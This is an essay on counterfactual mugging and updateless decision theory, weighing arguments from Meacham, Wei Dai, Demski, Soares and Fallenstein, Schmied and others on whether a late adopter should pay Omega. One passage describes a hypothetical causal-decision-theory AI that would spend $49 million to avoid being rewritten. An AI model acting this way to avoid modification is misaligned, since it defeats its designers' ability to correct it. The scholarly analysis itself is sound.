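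DiGiovanni (2026) gives a more general reply in *How to not do decision theory backwards*. Meacham thinks a rule is justified to the extent that it gives the intuitively correct prescriptions. DiGiovanni thinks this is backwards. He imagines a friend who plays an unfamiliar dice game because playing seems intuitive, and who then assigns the odds that would make playing sensible. On his account, a feeling that one should do something is a claim that there are good reasons to do it. The feeling may help us find those reasons, but it can't replace them. Nor can we pick a theory by its performance, because the theories disagree about what counts as performing well under uncertainty.

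This reply also weakens the refuser's case, because she can no longer argue that handing $100 to Omega for nothing is obviously absurd. She has to rely on the principle that choices should follow updated beliefs, and a supporter of paying can rely on the principle that choices should follow the policy that is best according to a prior.

### Choosing when you can see the outcome

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (2018) argues that functional decision theory, proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares, gives absurd advice about blackmail. He describes a person who will be ruined if his secret comes out, and who can keep it quiet by paying a blackmailer $1. The theory recommends refusing if the blackmailer is a reliable enough predictor, because people who refuse seldom receive such threats. Schwarz asks how that is even relevant, since the person is already being blackmailed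 and can't choose not to be. He stipulates that nothing like this will ever happen to the victim again, so refusing can't deter anyone.

Schwarz says much the same about someone who can see a million dollars in a transparent box. He defends CDT and DiGiovanni defends EDT, so they disagree about the ordinary Newcomb's problem, but they agree about cases where the agent already knows what each act will get her. Schwarz's verdicts rest on a view he states in a reply to a commenter, that how a situation came about is generally irrelevant to which choice in it is right. He would compare theories by their results across a wide range of problems, "no matter how these problems came about". On that test, whenever Omega asks for the money, an agent who refuses ends up $100 better off than one who pays. Schwarz admits that he can't prove his test is the better one, and that neither side can establish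 its verdict on blackmail from neutral premises.

Omega's request differs from blackmail in a way that helps Schwarz's argument. People known to refuse blackmailers are rarely threatened, and then only because the blackmailer made an error or threatened them regardless. They can defend their disposition by saying that it usually prevents the threat. This defense isn't available to people who would pay Omega, because Omega asks for the money whenever the coin lands tails, whatever it predicted. They are asked just as often as people who would refuse, and their disposition brings them money only on heads.

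### What the refuser concedes

These writers can all accept that a commitment to pay was worth having. If offered a binding contract before the toss and Omega's prediction, the late adopter should have been willing to pay up to $4,950 for it. In that sense she can wish she had been committed, since she would have chosen to be without knowing how the coin would land. But because the coin landed tails, she is $100 richer than she would have been with the contract.

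So by her own standards, her way of choosing is not always the best one to have. Meacham points out that CDT and EDT sometimes rank another pattern of behavior above the one their followers would show, and that, given some assumptions about the agent, this stops happening once she can bind herself. A refuser who could change how she decides before the next toss would become someone who pays, as a Son of X does.

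Wei Dai raised a related worry when he discussed anthropic updating with DiGiovanni. If agents who can modify themselves have good reason to stop updating, then most of the agents who ever exist may have stopped long ago, and it would be odd if almost nobody used the philosophically correct way of deciding. DiGiovanni replied that those agents don't update because their predecessors bound them, whereas "I just am not bound by any such predecessors". His only reason to stop updating is that he expects the change to help him in the future. That gives the late adopter a reason to commit before Omega's next toss but not to pay for the last one.

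## Choosing the policy an earlier self would have chosen

Some defenders of paying accept that the late adopter never committed herself and would gain nothing by committing now, but they deny that she needs a commitment. They think she should follow the policy that is best according to a prior that still gives heads an even chance. She can work out which policy that is as easily after the toss as before it.

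### Running Omega's request through UDT

Wei Dai arrived at UDT by asking how an AI's decision algorithm should work. The algorithm, S, takes everything the AI remembers and perceives as input and outputs the AI's action. Dai treats the world as a program that runs S at certain points. Choosing S's output for a given input therefore determines what happens wherever the program runs S on that input. It also determines the result of any other computation that must match S, such as an accurate prediction of S's output.

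In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai writes counterfactual mugging as a short program of this kind. His labels are the reverse of Nesov's, since his program asks for the money on heads and pays out on tails. With Nesov's labels, it works as follows. The AI starts with $100. If the coin lands tails, the program runs S on the input "tails" and takes away $100 if S answers "give $100". If the coin lands heads, the program runs Omega's prediction of how S would answer "tails", and adds $10,000 if the prediction is "give $100". The AI weights the two runs equally, so the value of an answer is:

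0.5 × (balance after tails) + 0.5 × (balance after heads)

An AI that pays ends with $0 on tails and $10,100 on heads, an average of $5,050. One that refuses ends with $100 either way, so the difference is the same $4,950 as before. Omega doesn't have to be very reliable, because at these stakes paying has the higher average whenever it raises the chance that Omega predicts payment by more than one percentage point.

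The AI uses its observation of tails to identify which input it is responding to, but not to rule out the heads run. Under Dai's rule, it can ignore a run only if that run never calls S on the present input and doesn't depend on S's output in any other way. The heads run depends on that output through Omega's prediction.

Most decisions aren't like this, and in those cases UDT gives the same answers as updating. Dai's example is an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the AI has to state the probability that the ball will be red. It scores best by stating the share of red balls among those left, which is also what an ordinary updateful agent would say.

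*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport 2025) gives a variation that shows more exactly when an updateless agent uses its evidence. It also has Omega ask for the money on heads, but in Nesov's labels, Omega asks for $10 on tails and pays $100 on heads. The coin has an unknown bias, and you watch Omega toss it a few times before the toss that counts. Suppose that on heads Omega considers only what you would have done on tails after seeing the same practice tosses. You should then use them to estimate the bias, and pay if the chance of tails is below 10/11. Suppose instead that Omega considers what you would have done after every possible run of practice tosses, and pays according to your overall chance of giving up the $10. You should then pay regardless of what the practice tosses showed. An updateless agent updates on a piece of information exactly when Omega also updates on it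 in reasoning about the other outcome. In Nesov's problem, Omega's payment on heads depends on what you do after seeing tails, so a UDT agent still takes heads into account after seeing tails.

Dai's 2009 algorithm chose one output at a time. He revised it in 2010 after finding an apparent counterexample to his assumption that optimizing each local act would also optimize the whole strategy, as he explains in a passage quoted in *UDT1.01*. Demski and colleagues give the example of an agent that presses a red or a green button, forgets doing so, and presses again, knowing that this is the second time. Pressing green twice earns $10, pressing red twice earns $5, and pressing one of each earns nothing. An agent that chooses both presses together presses green twice, but one that chooses each press separately presses red if it thinks the other press is more than two-thirds likely to be red.

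McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the revised calculation as:

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

Here f is a complete mapping from inputs to outputs, E ranges over the ways the world might run, M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent implements f, and U(E) is how much the agent values E. The agent finds the best mapping before it considers any input, then looks up the matching output when an input arrives. The old and new algorithms give the same answer to Omega's request because it involves only one decision. The best mapping pairs "tails, asked for $100" with "pay".

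This procedure doesn't depend on when the agent started using it, because a mapping from inputs to outputs only lists what someone does in each situation. If the late adopter finds the reasoning persuasive on Tuesday and pays, then it was already true on Monday that she would pay on tails, and a reliable Omega would have predicted it. Had the coin landed heads, she would have collected $10,000 without having thought about decision theory. So she can act on the policy her earlier self would have chosen, and a perfect predictor would have treated her like someone who had been updateless for years.

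It is harder to say whether she has a reason to do so. Dai asked what S should be, which is a designer's question. A commenter on his post proposed that S should do what its creator would have wanted, as if the creator had filled in a table with the best output for every input. A creator writing the table before the toss would enter "give $100". The late adopter is filling in only one entry herself, and she already knows it is the one that costs money.

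### A rule that requires no plan

Meacham proposed a similar rule in a paper on academic decision theory. His rule evaluates "comprehensive strategies", each of which specifies an act for every decision problem the agent could face. A decision problem, in this sense, consists of her credences, her utilities and the acts open to her. Meacham gives the value of a strategy as:

CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × iu(w)

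CS is the proposition that she acts on a particular comprehensive strategy, and w ranges over the ways the world might be. ic(w : CS) is her initial credence in w on the supposition that she follows the strategy, and iu(w) is how much she initially valued w. The sum is the strategy's cohesive expected utility. She should do whatever the strategy with the highest cohesive expected utility prescribes for the problem she now faces.

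Two strategies might differ only in whether she pays or refuses when she is certain of tails. If her initial credence in heads was 0.5, and following the paying strategy is accompanied by Omega's having predicted payment, then the paying strategy has an expected value $4,950 higher. The rule uses her present certainty of tails to determine which of the strategy's instructions applies, but not to rank the strategies.

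Like the standard theory, the rule has an evidential and a causal version, which differ in how they interpret ic(w : CS). The evidential version requires her to pay, while the causal version requires it only if, according to her initial credences, her strategy could still influence Omega's prediction.

Meacham stresses that an agent can follow this rule without willpower, plans, foresight or any earlier commitment. In a 2009 draft he called it "committal" decision theory, a name that rather suggests a commitment is needed. He calls it "cohesive" decision theory in the version published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2010.

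He contrasts it in this respect with the views of Edward McClennen, David Gauthier and Michael Bratman. McClennen defends "resolute choice", which Schmied summarizes as the claim that it is rational to follow through on plans even when they become locally harmful. Suppose a woman heard about Omega on Monday, could find nobody to sign a contract with, and simply decided that she would pay. When the coin lands tails, she faces no penalty for changing her mind, but under resolute choice it is rational for her to pay because she planned to. That may be good advice, but it doesn't help the late adopter, who never made a plan to pay.

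The case of Eve and the infinitely divided apple shows the same contrast. Plan-based views can require her to stop at the millionth piece if she had earlier planned to stop there. Meacham's cohesive decision theory permits her to stop at some point even if she had never planned anything. It is therefore more useful to the late adopter than plan-based views are.

### When she isn't sure what she used to believe

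People don't usually remember their first credences, if they ever had any precise ones. Meacham offers a second formula that needs only her present opinion about what they might have been:

CoEU₂(CS) = Σᵢ cr(icᵢ) × Σ_w icᵢ(w : CS) × u(w)

Each icᵢ is one set of initial credences she may have had, and cr(icᵢ) is how confident she now is that she had it. The inner sum is the strategy's expected utility under those credences, calculated with her present utilities, u. The outer sum averages these expected utilities, weighted by cr(icᵢ).

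Suppose she is 90% confident that her initial credences gave heads 0.5, and 10% confident that they ruled heads out. Paying is worth $4,950 in the first case and −$100 in the second:

0.9 × $4,950 + 0.1 × (−$100) = $4,445

Refusing is still worth nothing, so she should pay. If these are the only two possibilities, she should pay as long as she is more than about 2% confident that she started with a credence of 0.5 in heads. Her present credence in heads is zero throughout, so under the formula her reason to pay comes from doubt about her past beliefs rather than doubt about the coin.

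This version has an advantage for someone who adopts updateless reasoning late. Its recommendation depends only on what she now believes, what she now values and what she can now do. Nobody can object that it makes her choice depend on a forgotten fact about her childhood. It also respects Hedden's ban on direct dependence on past attitudes, though it still treats her own past differently from other people's. If she learned that a stranger had started out with 0.5, the formula would give that fact no special weight. (What should count as her "initial" credences is a separate difficulty.)

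### Why should her old credences count?

Meacham says several people asked him why an agent should choose acts that seem reasonable by her initial credences rather than her current ones. He thinks this worry is natural but hard to turn into a good objection. If "reasonable" means what the standard theory prescribes, the objector has assumed the standard theory. If it means what his own theory prescribes, an agent who follows his theory is doing what is reasonable given her current credences, because his theory prescribes what she should do when she has them.

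The reply works as a defense, but a refuser can use it too. Suppose Meacham asked her why it is reasonable to ignore the strategy that was best by her initial credences. She could answer that if "reasonable" means what cohesive decision theory prescribes, he has assumed his own theory, and that if it means what the standard theory prescribes, refusing is reasonable. Since each side can show that the other's question is loaded, the reply doesn't help the late adopter, who hasn't yet chosen between the theories.

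Meacham also argues that his rule agrees with intuition better than the standard theory does in several cases. DiGiovanni rejects agreement with intuition as a test, but even if one accepts it, the results are mixed. Schmied discusses a version of a case by MacAskill in which you must take one of two transparent boxes. Taking the right-hand box will cover your living room in glitter, which will take hours to clean up. The left-hand box contains a bomb, which Omega put there because it predicted that you would take the right-hand one. Omega's predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion times.

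Beforehand, a policy of taking the left-hand box would almost certainly have saved you the cleaning, at a minute risk of death. If you would have accepted that risk, following the policy means taking the box even when you can see the bomb in it. This choice is rational on Meacham's theory, which Schmied counts as a drawback. The drawback is especially awkward if the theory's justification is that it fits our intuitions about cases. Handing $100 to Omega is a much milder example of following a policy at a known loss, and people's intuitions about that are divided too.

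Meacham admits that his rules have counterintuitive consequences. Suppose an alcoholic likes the atmosphere at her local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so under his rules she should go, even though she believes she will probably drink. He claims only that the standard theory's bad results count against it, and he allows that the standard theory may still be the most plausible overall. This doesn't show that someone who now holds the standard theory is making a mistake by keeping her $100.

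### The policy-selection argument

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, offer a reason that doesn't depend on intuitions about particular cases. They compare agents who select a policy with agents who first condition on what they observe and then select an act. The policy selector can always imitate the other agent, because "condition on everything you see, then do what looks best" is itself one of the policies she can select. The conditioning agent can't always imitate the policy selector. Writing p for the prior, u for utility and π for a policy:

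max E_p(u | π) ≥ E_p(u | the conditioning policy)

The maximum is over all policies, so it can't be lower than the value of any one of them. In counterfactual mugging, the maximum is $4,950, the expected value of paying, while the conditioning agent's policy of refusing is worth zero. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that policy selectors outperform conditioning agents whenever the two methods disagree.

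The inequality is correct arithmetic, but both sides use p, the prior from before the toss. Refusing is the better policy by the late adopter's present credences. The argument works for people who already judge policies by p, but it doesn't explain why she should.

Soares and Fallenstein's own example suggests that the argument is for people who build agents. A researcher can release a computer virus that will cost a wealthy trading AI $150 million unless the AI pays $100 million to stop it. The researcher also stands to lose from the virus, and so releases it only when confident that the AI will pay. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that if we were constructing an agent that might face such a threat, we should want one that refuses to pay. CDT also recommends constructing an agent that refuses. It recommends paying only when the choice is made after the virus has been released.

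They don't expect an agent to cross this gap by itself. They use "optimization target" to mean an agent's preferences together with its method of working out what would happen if it acted differently. An intelligent agent has reasons to get better at hitting its present target, but not to exchange it for another. To show this, they change the example so that the researcher has a copy of the AI's original code, and the AI can rewrite itself before the researcher decides whether to blackmail it. If the AI rewrote itself to refuse, a researcher who foresaw this from the old code would not blackmail it. But an AI following CDT sees no causal link between its own rewriting and what the copied code will do, so it prefers to stay as it is. If it were sure that the copy would turn down the rewrite, it would spend $49 million to avoid being rewritten.

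Soares and Fallenstein take this as a reason for programmers to install a better target at the start. The late adopter is in roughly the position of the unreformed AI, except that she has already been asked for the money. Their argument shows that anyone who designed her before the toss and wished her well should have made her a policy selector. It gives her a reason to pay now only if she adopts the designer's beliefs as well as the designer's good wishes.

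(Soares and Fallenstein trace policy selection back to Gauthier, among others, although Meacham groups Gauthier with the philosophers who appeal to earlier plans and commitments.)

### Wanting one act in the hypothetical and another in fact

Abram Demski's argument is about consistency. Suppose you set out for the grocery store, learn that it is closed, and go home. You have changed your mind about where to go, but not about what to do if the store is closed. It would be strange to intend to go even if the store was closed, and then turn back on learning that it was. Demski thinks a follower of CDT does something like this with Omega. Before the toss, she wants her later self to pay if the coin lands tails, but when it does, she keeps the money.

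Demski thinks that if your preferences haven't changed, learning that a hypothetical is true shouldn't change your view of what to do in it. He grants exceptions, which he considers important, for agents with limited time and computing power.

The refuser can point out that what you would do on tails also affects how much you receive on heads, whereas what you would do if the store was closed affects only how things go if it is closed. Before the toss, she wanted to pay on tails because of the money it would bring her on heads. Once heads is ruled out, that reason is gone, even though she values money exactly as she did before. Her change of mind can therefore be explained without confusion or a change of taste. Demski would reply that she should still regret being unable to hold to her earlier view, and that a theory is worse for leaving its followers with such regrets.

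The charge of inconsistency is serious against someone who considered the deal on Monday, wanted to pay, and refused on Tuesday. But the late adopter first considered the deal after the coin had landed, so she had no earlier preference for her refusal to contradict. At most, she would have been inconsistent if she had thought about it sooner.

Demski replied to a critic on this point that decision theory is thinking we do ahead of time to help us make later decisions. On this view, anyone puzzling over counterfactual mugging today is thinking ahead, and the best policy to choose in advance is to pay. The critic objected that this came close to winning the argument by definition, since we can just as well imagine facing Omega now with no time to prepare.

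They also accused each other of arguing in a circle. The critic said paying does better only on an average that includes heads, and whether heads should count was what they disagreed about. Demski said the critic was judging a way of deciding by the beliefs one has once in the situation, and that an argument of that form could justify any decision theory to its own followers. Both complaints seem fair. Demski tries to escape the circle by appealing to the purpose of decision theory. That appeal works for readers who may yet meet Omega, but it gives someone already facing Omega's request no reason to use her theory for that purpose.

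Demski concedes much of this. No agent reasons perfectly from the start, and one that refuses a few counterfactual muggings before it settles on paying hasn't clearly been irrational. He thinks the only clear mistake is to go on refusing forever. He also doubts that we can say much about an agent that appears from nowhere, faces a single choice and vanishes. Such an agent has had no chance to learn, so he would call any choice it made reasonable, including a refusal. A late adopter has had a life before Omega turned up, and Demski could say that she should have learned from it to think like someone who pays, but that is again a claim about what she should have been like beforehand.

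### Which updateless agents would stay that way

*Understanding Trust* develops the same idea formally, through theorems. Demski and colleagues say that a property "tiles" if an agent that has it isn't motivated to change it over time. They regard a decision theory as in some sense inconsistent if it recommends switching to another, as CDT does in Newcomb's problem. They want to know whether UDT does too.

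The proof is short for the version that selects a whole policy. Demski and colleagues assume that a policy's value depends only on the agent's outward behavior, not on whether the agent rewrites itself to produce it. Every policy that involves rewriting then has an equally good counterpart that produces the same behavior without rewriting, so no policy of rewriting can be strictly better than all the rest. They don't find this very satisfying, because an agent that settles everything in one calculation never has to trust a later self to do any thinking.

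The version that chooses one act at a time is more realistic in this respect, but an agent using it can fail to coordinate with itself, as it did with the two buttons, and might want to rewrite itself to fix that. One of their proofs assumes that such problems don't arise. Another assumes, among other things, that each rewrite changes only one later response and that the agent knows its later choices will follow the same rule, though not what they will be. The agent must also estimate the value of those choices as well as if it knew them. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They describe all these results as mathematical sketches.

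The theorems apply to agents that are already updateless. They don't show that an updateful agent should become updateless, and they don't favor paying over refusing. A policy selector whose prior gives heads probability 0.5 pays Omega. One whose prior already gives tails probability 1 values paying at −$100 and refuses. By the first theorem, neither wishes to be different. Someone who becomes updateless after the toss could turn into either agent and be content with the result, so her contentment doesn't show which one she ought to become.

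### Are policies and acts separate questions?

In a later essay, *Coherent Care*, Demski argues against settling the dispute by saying that paying is the best policy and refusing is the best act. UDT and the standard theories would then answer different questions, and the late adopter could agree with both while keeping her money.

Demski distinguishes a decision-point, which is a state of mind and a set of available acts, from a decision problem, which also specifies how an agent's way of choosing leads to a result. A woman who is certain of tails and can pay or refuse is at a decision-point. Her decision problem also includes the toss, the prediction and what happens on heads. Demski thinks we need the whole problem to test a theory, because otherwise we may blame the theory for what it recommends in situations its followers could never get into. With transparent boxes and a perfect predictor,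 for example, some ways of choosing guarantee that you will never see an empty box. If we judge ways of choosing by their average results across the whole problem, those that pay Omega do better.

This defense of updatelessness doesn't work quite so well for Omega as for the boxes. Being willing to pay Omega doesn't keep someone out of the bad situation, because the coin still lands tails half the time. So the case for paying has to rest on the average payoff, and the late adopter can again ask why she should care about an average that includes outcomes she knows didn't happen.

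In *Coherent Care*, Demski's deeper objection to the truce is that an agent is a collection of decisions with a shared purpose, so good advice shouldn't set some of them against others. One test he considers is whether a change would be better as judged from at least one decision-point and worse as judged from none. Paying Omega easily passes this test if the agent cares about both outcomes at every decision-point. But if the agent, on seeing tails, cares only about the world where the coin landed tails, paying fails the test, because it costs the agent $100 to benefit a heads self whose winnings it doesn't value. Demski accepts that an agent may want its utility "in the real world, not some other one", and that such an agent is allowed to refuse. He adds that he hasn't completely worked this picture out. If it is right, whether the late adopter has a reason to pay depends partly on what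 she cares about now.

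## Reasons to pay that start from present beliefs

Some people who would pay Omega agree with the refuser that a person should act on what she believes and values now, after taking in all her evidence. They disagree with the refuser about what those beliefs and values are. If she cares what happens in a world where the coin landed heads, or suspects that she is a simulation Omega is running, paying can have the higher expected value given what she now believes and values. This is true regardless of when, or whether, she adopted updateless reasoning.

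### If a heads world exists

Schmied's *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* (2026) imagines an AI that someone blackmails the moment it is created, before it can commit itself to anything. Schmied sees three ways to make sense of its refusing to pay. Perhaps other branches of reality exist, and its refusal affects what happens there. Perhaps refusing changes the past, so that the blackmail never happened. Or perhaps the AI is an abstract computation, which settles both what its body does and what the blackmailer predicted. These are all claims about what exists, and Schmied complains that defenders of functional decision theory leave them unstated. (Schmied accepts something like them. The last essay in the sequence *Decision theory and metaphysics* argues that the metaphysics the theory needs is true.)

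Changing Omega's past prediction would not help the agent, because the coin would still have landed tails and Omega pays nothing on tails, whatever it predicted. In the blackmail case, a different prediction would have helped, since the blackmailer acted because of the prediction and would not otherwise have sent the threat.

She may have a more promising reason to pay if a heads world exists alongside the tails world, with a version of her in each. If she pays, she is $100 poorer and can expect that her counterpart is $10,000 richer. If she cares equally about both, she counts this as a total gain of $9,900, or an average of $4,950 per world. That average equals her expected gain from before the toss, even though she is now certain which world she is in.

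*Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* points out that a follower of EDT can reason this way without modifying herself, since her paying is evidence of what Omega predicted in the other world. A follower of orthodox CDT can't, because nothing she does here affects the other world causally. The follower of EDT doesn't have to be sure that the other world exists. If her credence in it is q, and she values money there as much as money here, she should pay whenever 10,000q is more than 100, that is, when q is above one percent. This reasoning extends Stastny's argument to people born into the problem.

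Nesov's stipulation about the deterministic coin was meant to rule out this reason to pay, and it does so even for someone who cares about every quantum branch equally. If a fraction f of the branches show heads, the average gain per branch from paying is 10,000f − 100(1 − f), which is negative when f is below 1/101.

This argument works less well against modal realism, the view that every possible world exists. A world that began slightly differently could have the same laws as ours and a coin that landed heads. When Wei Dai introduced UDT, he suggested an even larger multiverse as the default, one in which every mathematical structure exists physically, since we can't rule it out. In a reply to *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, he says that updatelessness about ordinary facts fits such views very well. If all possible worlds exist, it is hard to see why you should give no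 weight to the ones you don't observe.

But these views add many worlds besides the heads world, including one where No-mega pays $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. Suppose she gives her own world a weight of 1, the heads world a weight of w, and No-mega's world a weight of n. Paying is then better only if w − n is more than 0.01. The problem stipulates Omega and not No-mega, but she can't infer from a stipulation about her own world which other worlds exist or how much each should count.

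### Caring about a world that does not exist

Someone else might believe that only the tails world exists and still care how things would have gone on heads. She has the same credences as the refuser but different utilities, the u(w) in Meacham's formula. Whether Omega would have given her $10,000 had the coin landed heads is a fact about the actual world, and she can value that fact. If a dollar she would have won is worth k times as much to her as a dollar she has, then under EDT she should pay whenever k is above 0.01. Dai allowed for this too, noting that if we have direct preferences about mathematical structures, those structures don't need to exist physically.

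Schmied calls this "just a formal trick", arguing that nobody cares about something she doesn't at some level believe is real. That seems a little hasty, since a man may care a great deal whether his wife would have stood by him if he had gone bankrupt. But he cares because he wants to know what his actual marriage is like. It is much harder to find someone who cares about a nonexistent person's bank balance for that person's sake.

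One LessWrong contributor proposed that updating be understood as becoming indifferent to possible worlds in which one doesn't exist as a conscious observer, rather than as discovering that those worlds are impossible. Deleting a world from an expected-value calculation leads to the same choices as giving everything in it a value of zero. So refusing to pay doesn't show that the refuser respects evidence the payer ignores, and the two may just care about different things. Taken strictly, though, this indifference doesn't cover Omega's deal, since the refuser would be conscious and collecting $10,000 if the coin had landed heads. To refuse on this ground, she must also be indifferent to worlds in which she exists but has seen something else.

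She can also care about the heads world less than the tails world without ignoring it. Another contributor changed the stakes so that Omega asks for $100 and would have paid $101. A fully updateless agent still pays, but someone who cares even slightly less about the heads world refuses, because paying is worthwhile only if heads counts for more than 100/101 as much as tails. The same contributor suggested that a person's concern for others might stay fixed while her concern for herself shifts with what she observes. Such a person might pay if the $10,000 would have gone to famine relief, but refuse if it would have gone to her.

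None of this gives someone a reason to pay if she doesn't already care about the heads world. Suppose the late adopter values only what actually happens and wonders whether to start caring about that world. By her present values, the change would cost her $100 and bring her nothing, just as committing to pay would. Stastny describes having preferences about counterfactual worlds as "one description of what it means to be updateless", so a person who acquires such preferences in order to pay is adopting updatelessness.

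Caring about other worlds also stops being a reason to pay when the coin is a mathematical fact. Suppose Omega would have paid if the trillionth digit of π were odd, but it is even. There is no possible world in which it is odd, and Stastny finds it nonsensical to have intrinsic preferences about impossible worlds. Dai agrees that it seems to make no sense to think impossible worlds exist. Stastny does allow that there might be a possible world where Omega bet on the opposite parity and a version of the agent stands to gain.

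### Perhaps she is the simulation

The other route starts from how Omega makes its prediction. It might run a detailed simulation of her and watch what the simulation does. Suppose it does this only if the coin lands heads, because it needs the prediction only in that case. The simulated woman is told that the coin landed tails and asked for $100, exactly as the real woman would be after tails. So a woman who hears the request can't tell whether she is the real woman after tails or the simulation after heads.

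If she is the simulation, paying costs no real money and causes Omega to give the real woman $10,000. Let p be her credence that she is the simulation, and suppose that she cares about the real woman's money as her own:

V(p) = 10,000p − 100(1 − p) = 10,100p − 100

| Credence that she is the simulation | Value of paying |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | $4,950 |
| 1/3 | about $3,267 |
| 1/101 | $0 |
| 0 | −$100 |

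This is the same formula as for the value of committing to pay, with p in place of her credence in heads. In this version p equals her credence in heads, because the simulation exists only if the coin landed heads. Being unsure whether she is the simulation therefore makes her unsure again how the coin landed.

But Omega has told her the coin landed tails, and Omega never lies. If she is the simulation, that statement is false, which is why Stastny says the argument subtly violates the assumption of an honest Omega. Someone who believes Omega sets p to zero and keeps her money. A defender can answer that the simulation also contains a coin, which did land tails. Omega is then truthful, but she can no longer infer from its statement how the coin that decides the $10,000 landed.

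### What the probability should be

If she takes the possibility seriously, she needs a rule for self-locating beliefs, meaning beliefs about who or where she is in the world. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* defines the main rules.

Under the self-indication assumption, she should weight each possible world in proportion to how many observations like hers it contains. Each world contains one request for money, made to the real woman if the coin landed tails and to the simulation if it landed heads. The coin was fair, so p is 1/2.

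Under the self-sampling assumption, she should favor a world in proportion to the share of observations in it, within some reference class, that are like hers. Suppose she counts only her own meetings with Omega. On tails there is one meeting, a request. On heads there are two, the simulated request and the real payout, so only half are requests. Tails is then twice as likely as heads, and p is 1/3. If she also counts n other observations that occur either way, p becomes (n + 1)/(2n + 3), which is already above 0.49 when n is 100. The narrowest version of the rule only excludes worlds that contain no observation like hers. Heads and tails both contain one, so p is 1/2 again.

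(The self-indication assumption also goes by the name "thirding", because it gives heads a probability of one third in the story of Beauty and her wakings. Here it gives one half.)

The choice of rule hardly matters for Nesov's stakes, because all these values are far above 1/101. It matters more when the prize and the payment are close. One LessWrong reader imagined an Omega that asks for $101 on tails, and on heads runs two simulations and would have paid $100. Before the toss, paying is worth −$0.50. But under the self-indication assumption, the person asked is probably one of the simulations (p is 2/3). If she follows EDT and counts the full $100 whichever simulation she is, she counts one prize twice, and paying looks worth (2/3 × $100) − (1/3 × $101), or $33. The same combination of EDT and the self-indication assumption led to Beauty's losing pair of bets. Stastny notes that CDT has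 a similar problem when combined with the self-sampling assumption.

Under EDT, this route to paying requires only some doubt about the coin, whatever its source, but under CDT it also requires that she might be what Omega consults. Suppose Omega predicts her without simulating anyone, but a penniless friend has resolved that if the coin lands heads, he will make a copy of her and have it hear a perfect imitation of Omega's request. The copy's answer has no effect on Omega. When she hears the request, she can be only half sure that the coin landed tails. A follower of CDT refuses, because paying loses $100 if she is real and achieves nothing if she is the copy, for an expected loss of $50. A follower of EDT pays, because the coin may have landed heads and paying is evidence that Omega predicted payment, so she values paying at $4,950. It is odd, though, that her friend's plan should determine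 whether she pays.

### What a follower of CDT can justify

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, show in general how far CDT can get by this method. In their framework, the world contains "dependants", things whose behavior depends on the agent's policy, such as a predictor or a like-minded twin. A function specifies how each dependant will behave under each policy, including policies of choosing at random with given odds.

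Suppose these functions are differentiable, so that the dependants respond smoothly to small changes in her policy. Cooper and colleagues then assign her credences about which dependant she might be, using a modified version of thirding that gives more weight to dependants that respond more strongly. They prove that if she has these credences and expects to follow a policy that is best from the earlier standpoint, no other act would cause a better expected result, so CDT permits her to follow it.

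Their appendix extends the theorem to agents who may observe different things, as Omega's deal requires. If Omega's chance of paying on heads equals her chance r of paying on tails, her expected gain before the toss is $4,950r. This rises until r is 1, so always paying is the only policy that passes. With the simplest choice of weights, her credence that she is Omega's prediction is 1/2.

In other problems, policies besides the best one can also pass. A policy passes if the expected value has no upward slope in any direction from it. This is true of the best policy, but also wherever the slope is zero, even at the bottom of a dip. In one of their examples, a variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma, three policies pass: never cooperating, cooperating about 36% of the time and cooperating about 88% of the time. The last is the best policy available, and cooperating 36% of the time is the worst. The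 Omega who runs two simulations is a simpler example. If it gives $100 only when both simulations pay, a follower of CDT will do whatever they expect to do, whether that is paying or refusing.

It also matters that a dependant's behavior changes smoothly with the policy. If it can jump at some exact policy, then in some problems no reasonable rule for self-locating belief lets CDT endorse the best policy. Cooper and colleagues call a rule reasonable, roughly, if it gives some credence to being any exact copy that might exist and none to being in a situation that can't arise. They also assume that dependants who choose at random do so independently each time, and they show that this assumption is needed.

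Cooper and colleagues were looking for beliefs that would justify good policies, and they found some, but the theorem doesn't show that the late adopter ought to hold them. DiGiovanni calls it "bizarrely ad hoc" to adjust how one updates to suit one's theory of choice, and says he can't think of another domain where beliefs should track normative uncertainty like this. If he is right, she needs some independent reason to think that she might be Omega's prediction.

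### When Omega predicts some other way

A literal simulation would give the agent a reason to pay that starts from her present beliefs, but Omega may not run one. Detailed simulations take a lot of resources, as Stastny notes, and a rough simulation of a complicated mind may give different answers from the mind itself. Omega might instead have predicted her choice by reading her letters or proving a theorem about her.

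Schmied sets simulation aside for a related reason: functional decision theory is supposed to change what people do even when the predictor is right only 60% of the time. This doesn't rule out simulation, because a predictor that is often wrong may still simulate the agent some of the time. Cooper and colleagues model a predictor that is right 75% of the time as one that tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate the agent or guess. Similarly, an Omega that simulates her one time in five and otherwise guesses will be right 60% of the time. If it does this on heads, the self-indication assumption gives her a credence of 1/6 that she is the simulation, and paying still has an expected value of about $1,583. But she is entitled to that credence only if she thinks Omega really works this way. If Omega gets its 60% accuracy from reading her letters, the simulations are only a way to model that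 accuracy and don't justify the credence.

Cooper and colleagues suggest that she might identify with the prediction anyway. Perhaps whether she could be a given thing depends only on how it behaves, and an accurate prediction does whatever she does. Schmied answers that she has a full range of experiences and a bare prediction has none. To take seriously that she might be the prediction, she would have to doubt that she is having experiences at all, which even Descartes did not doubt. One commenter replied that an agent can be certain she is having experiences and still use a decision procedure that ignores this. That is true, but ignoring something she is certain of makes the procedure updateless, and this argument was supposed to avoid relying on updatelessness.

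Even a perfect simulation might not want to help the real woman. We have assumed so far that it values her money as its own, but a selfish simulation would have no use for her $10,000, and it will presumably stop running once it has answered. A little generosity would be enough to change this. At p = 1/2, paying has the higher expected value if the simulation values each of the real woman's dollars at more than one cent.

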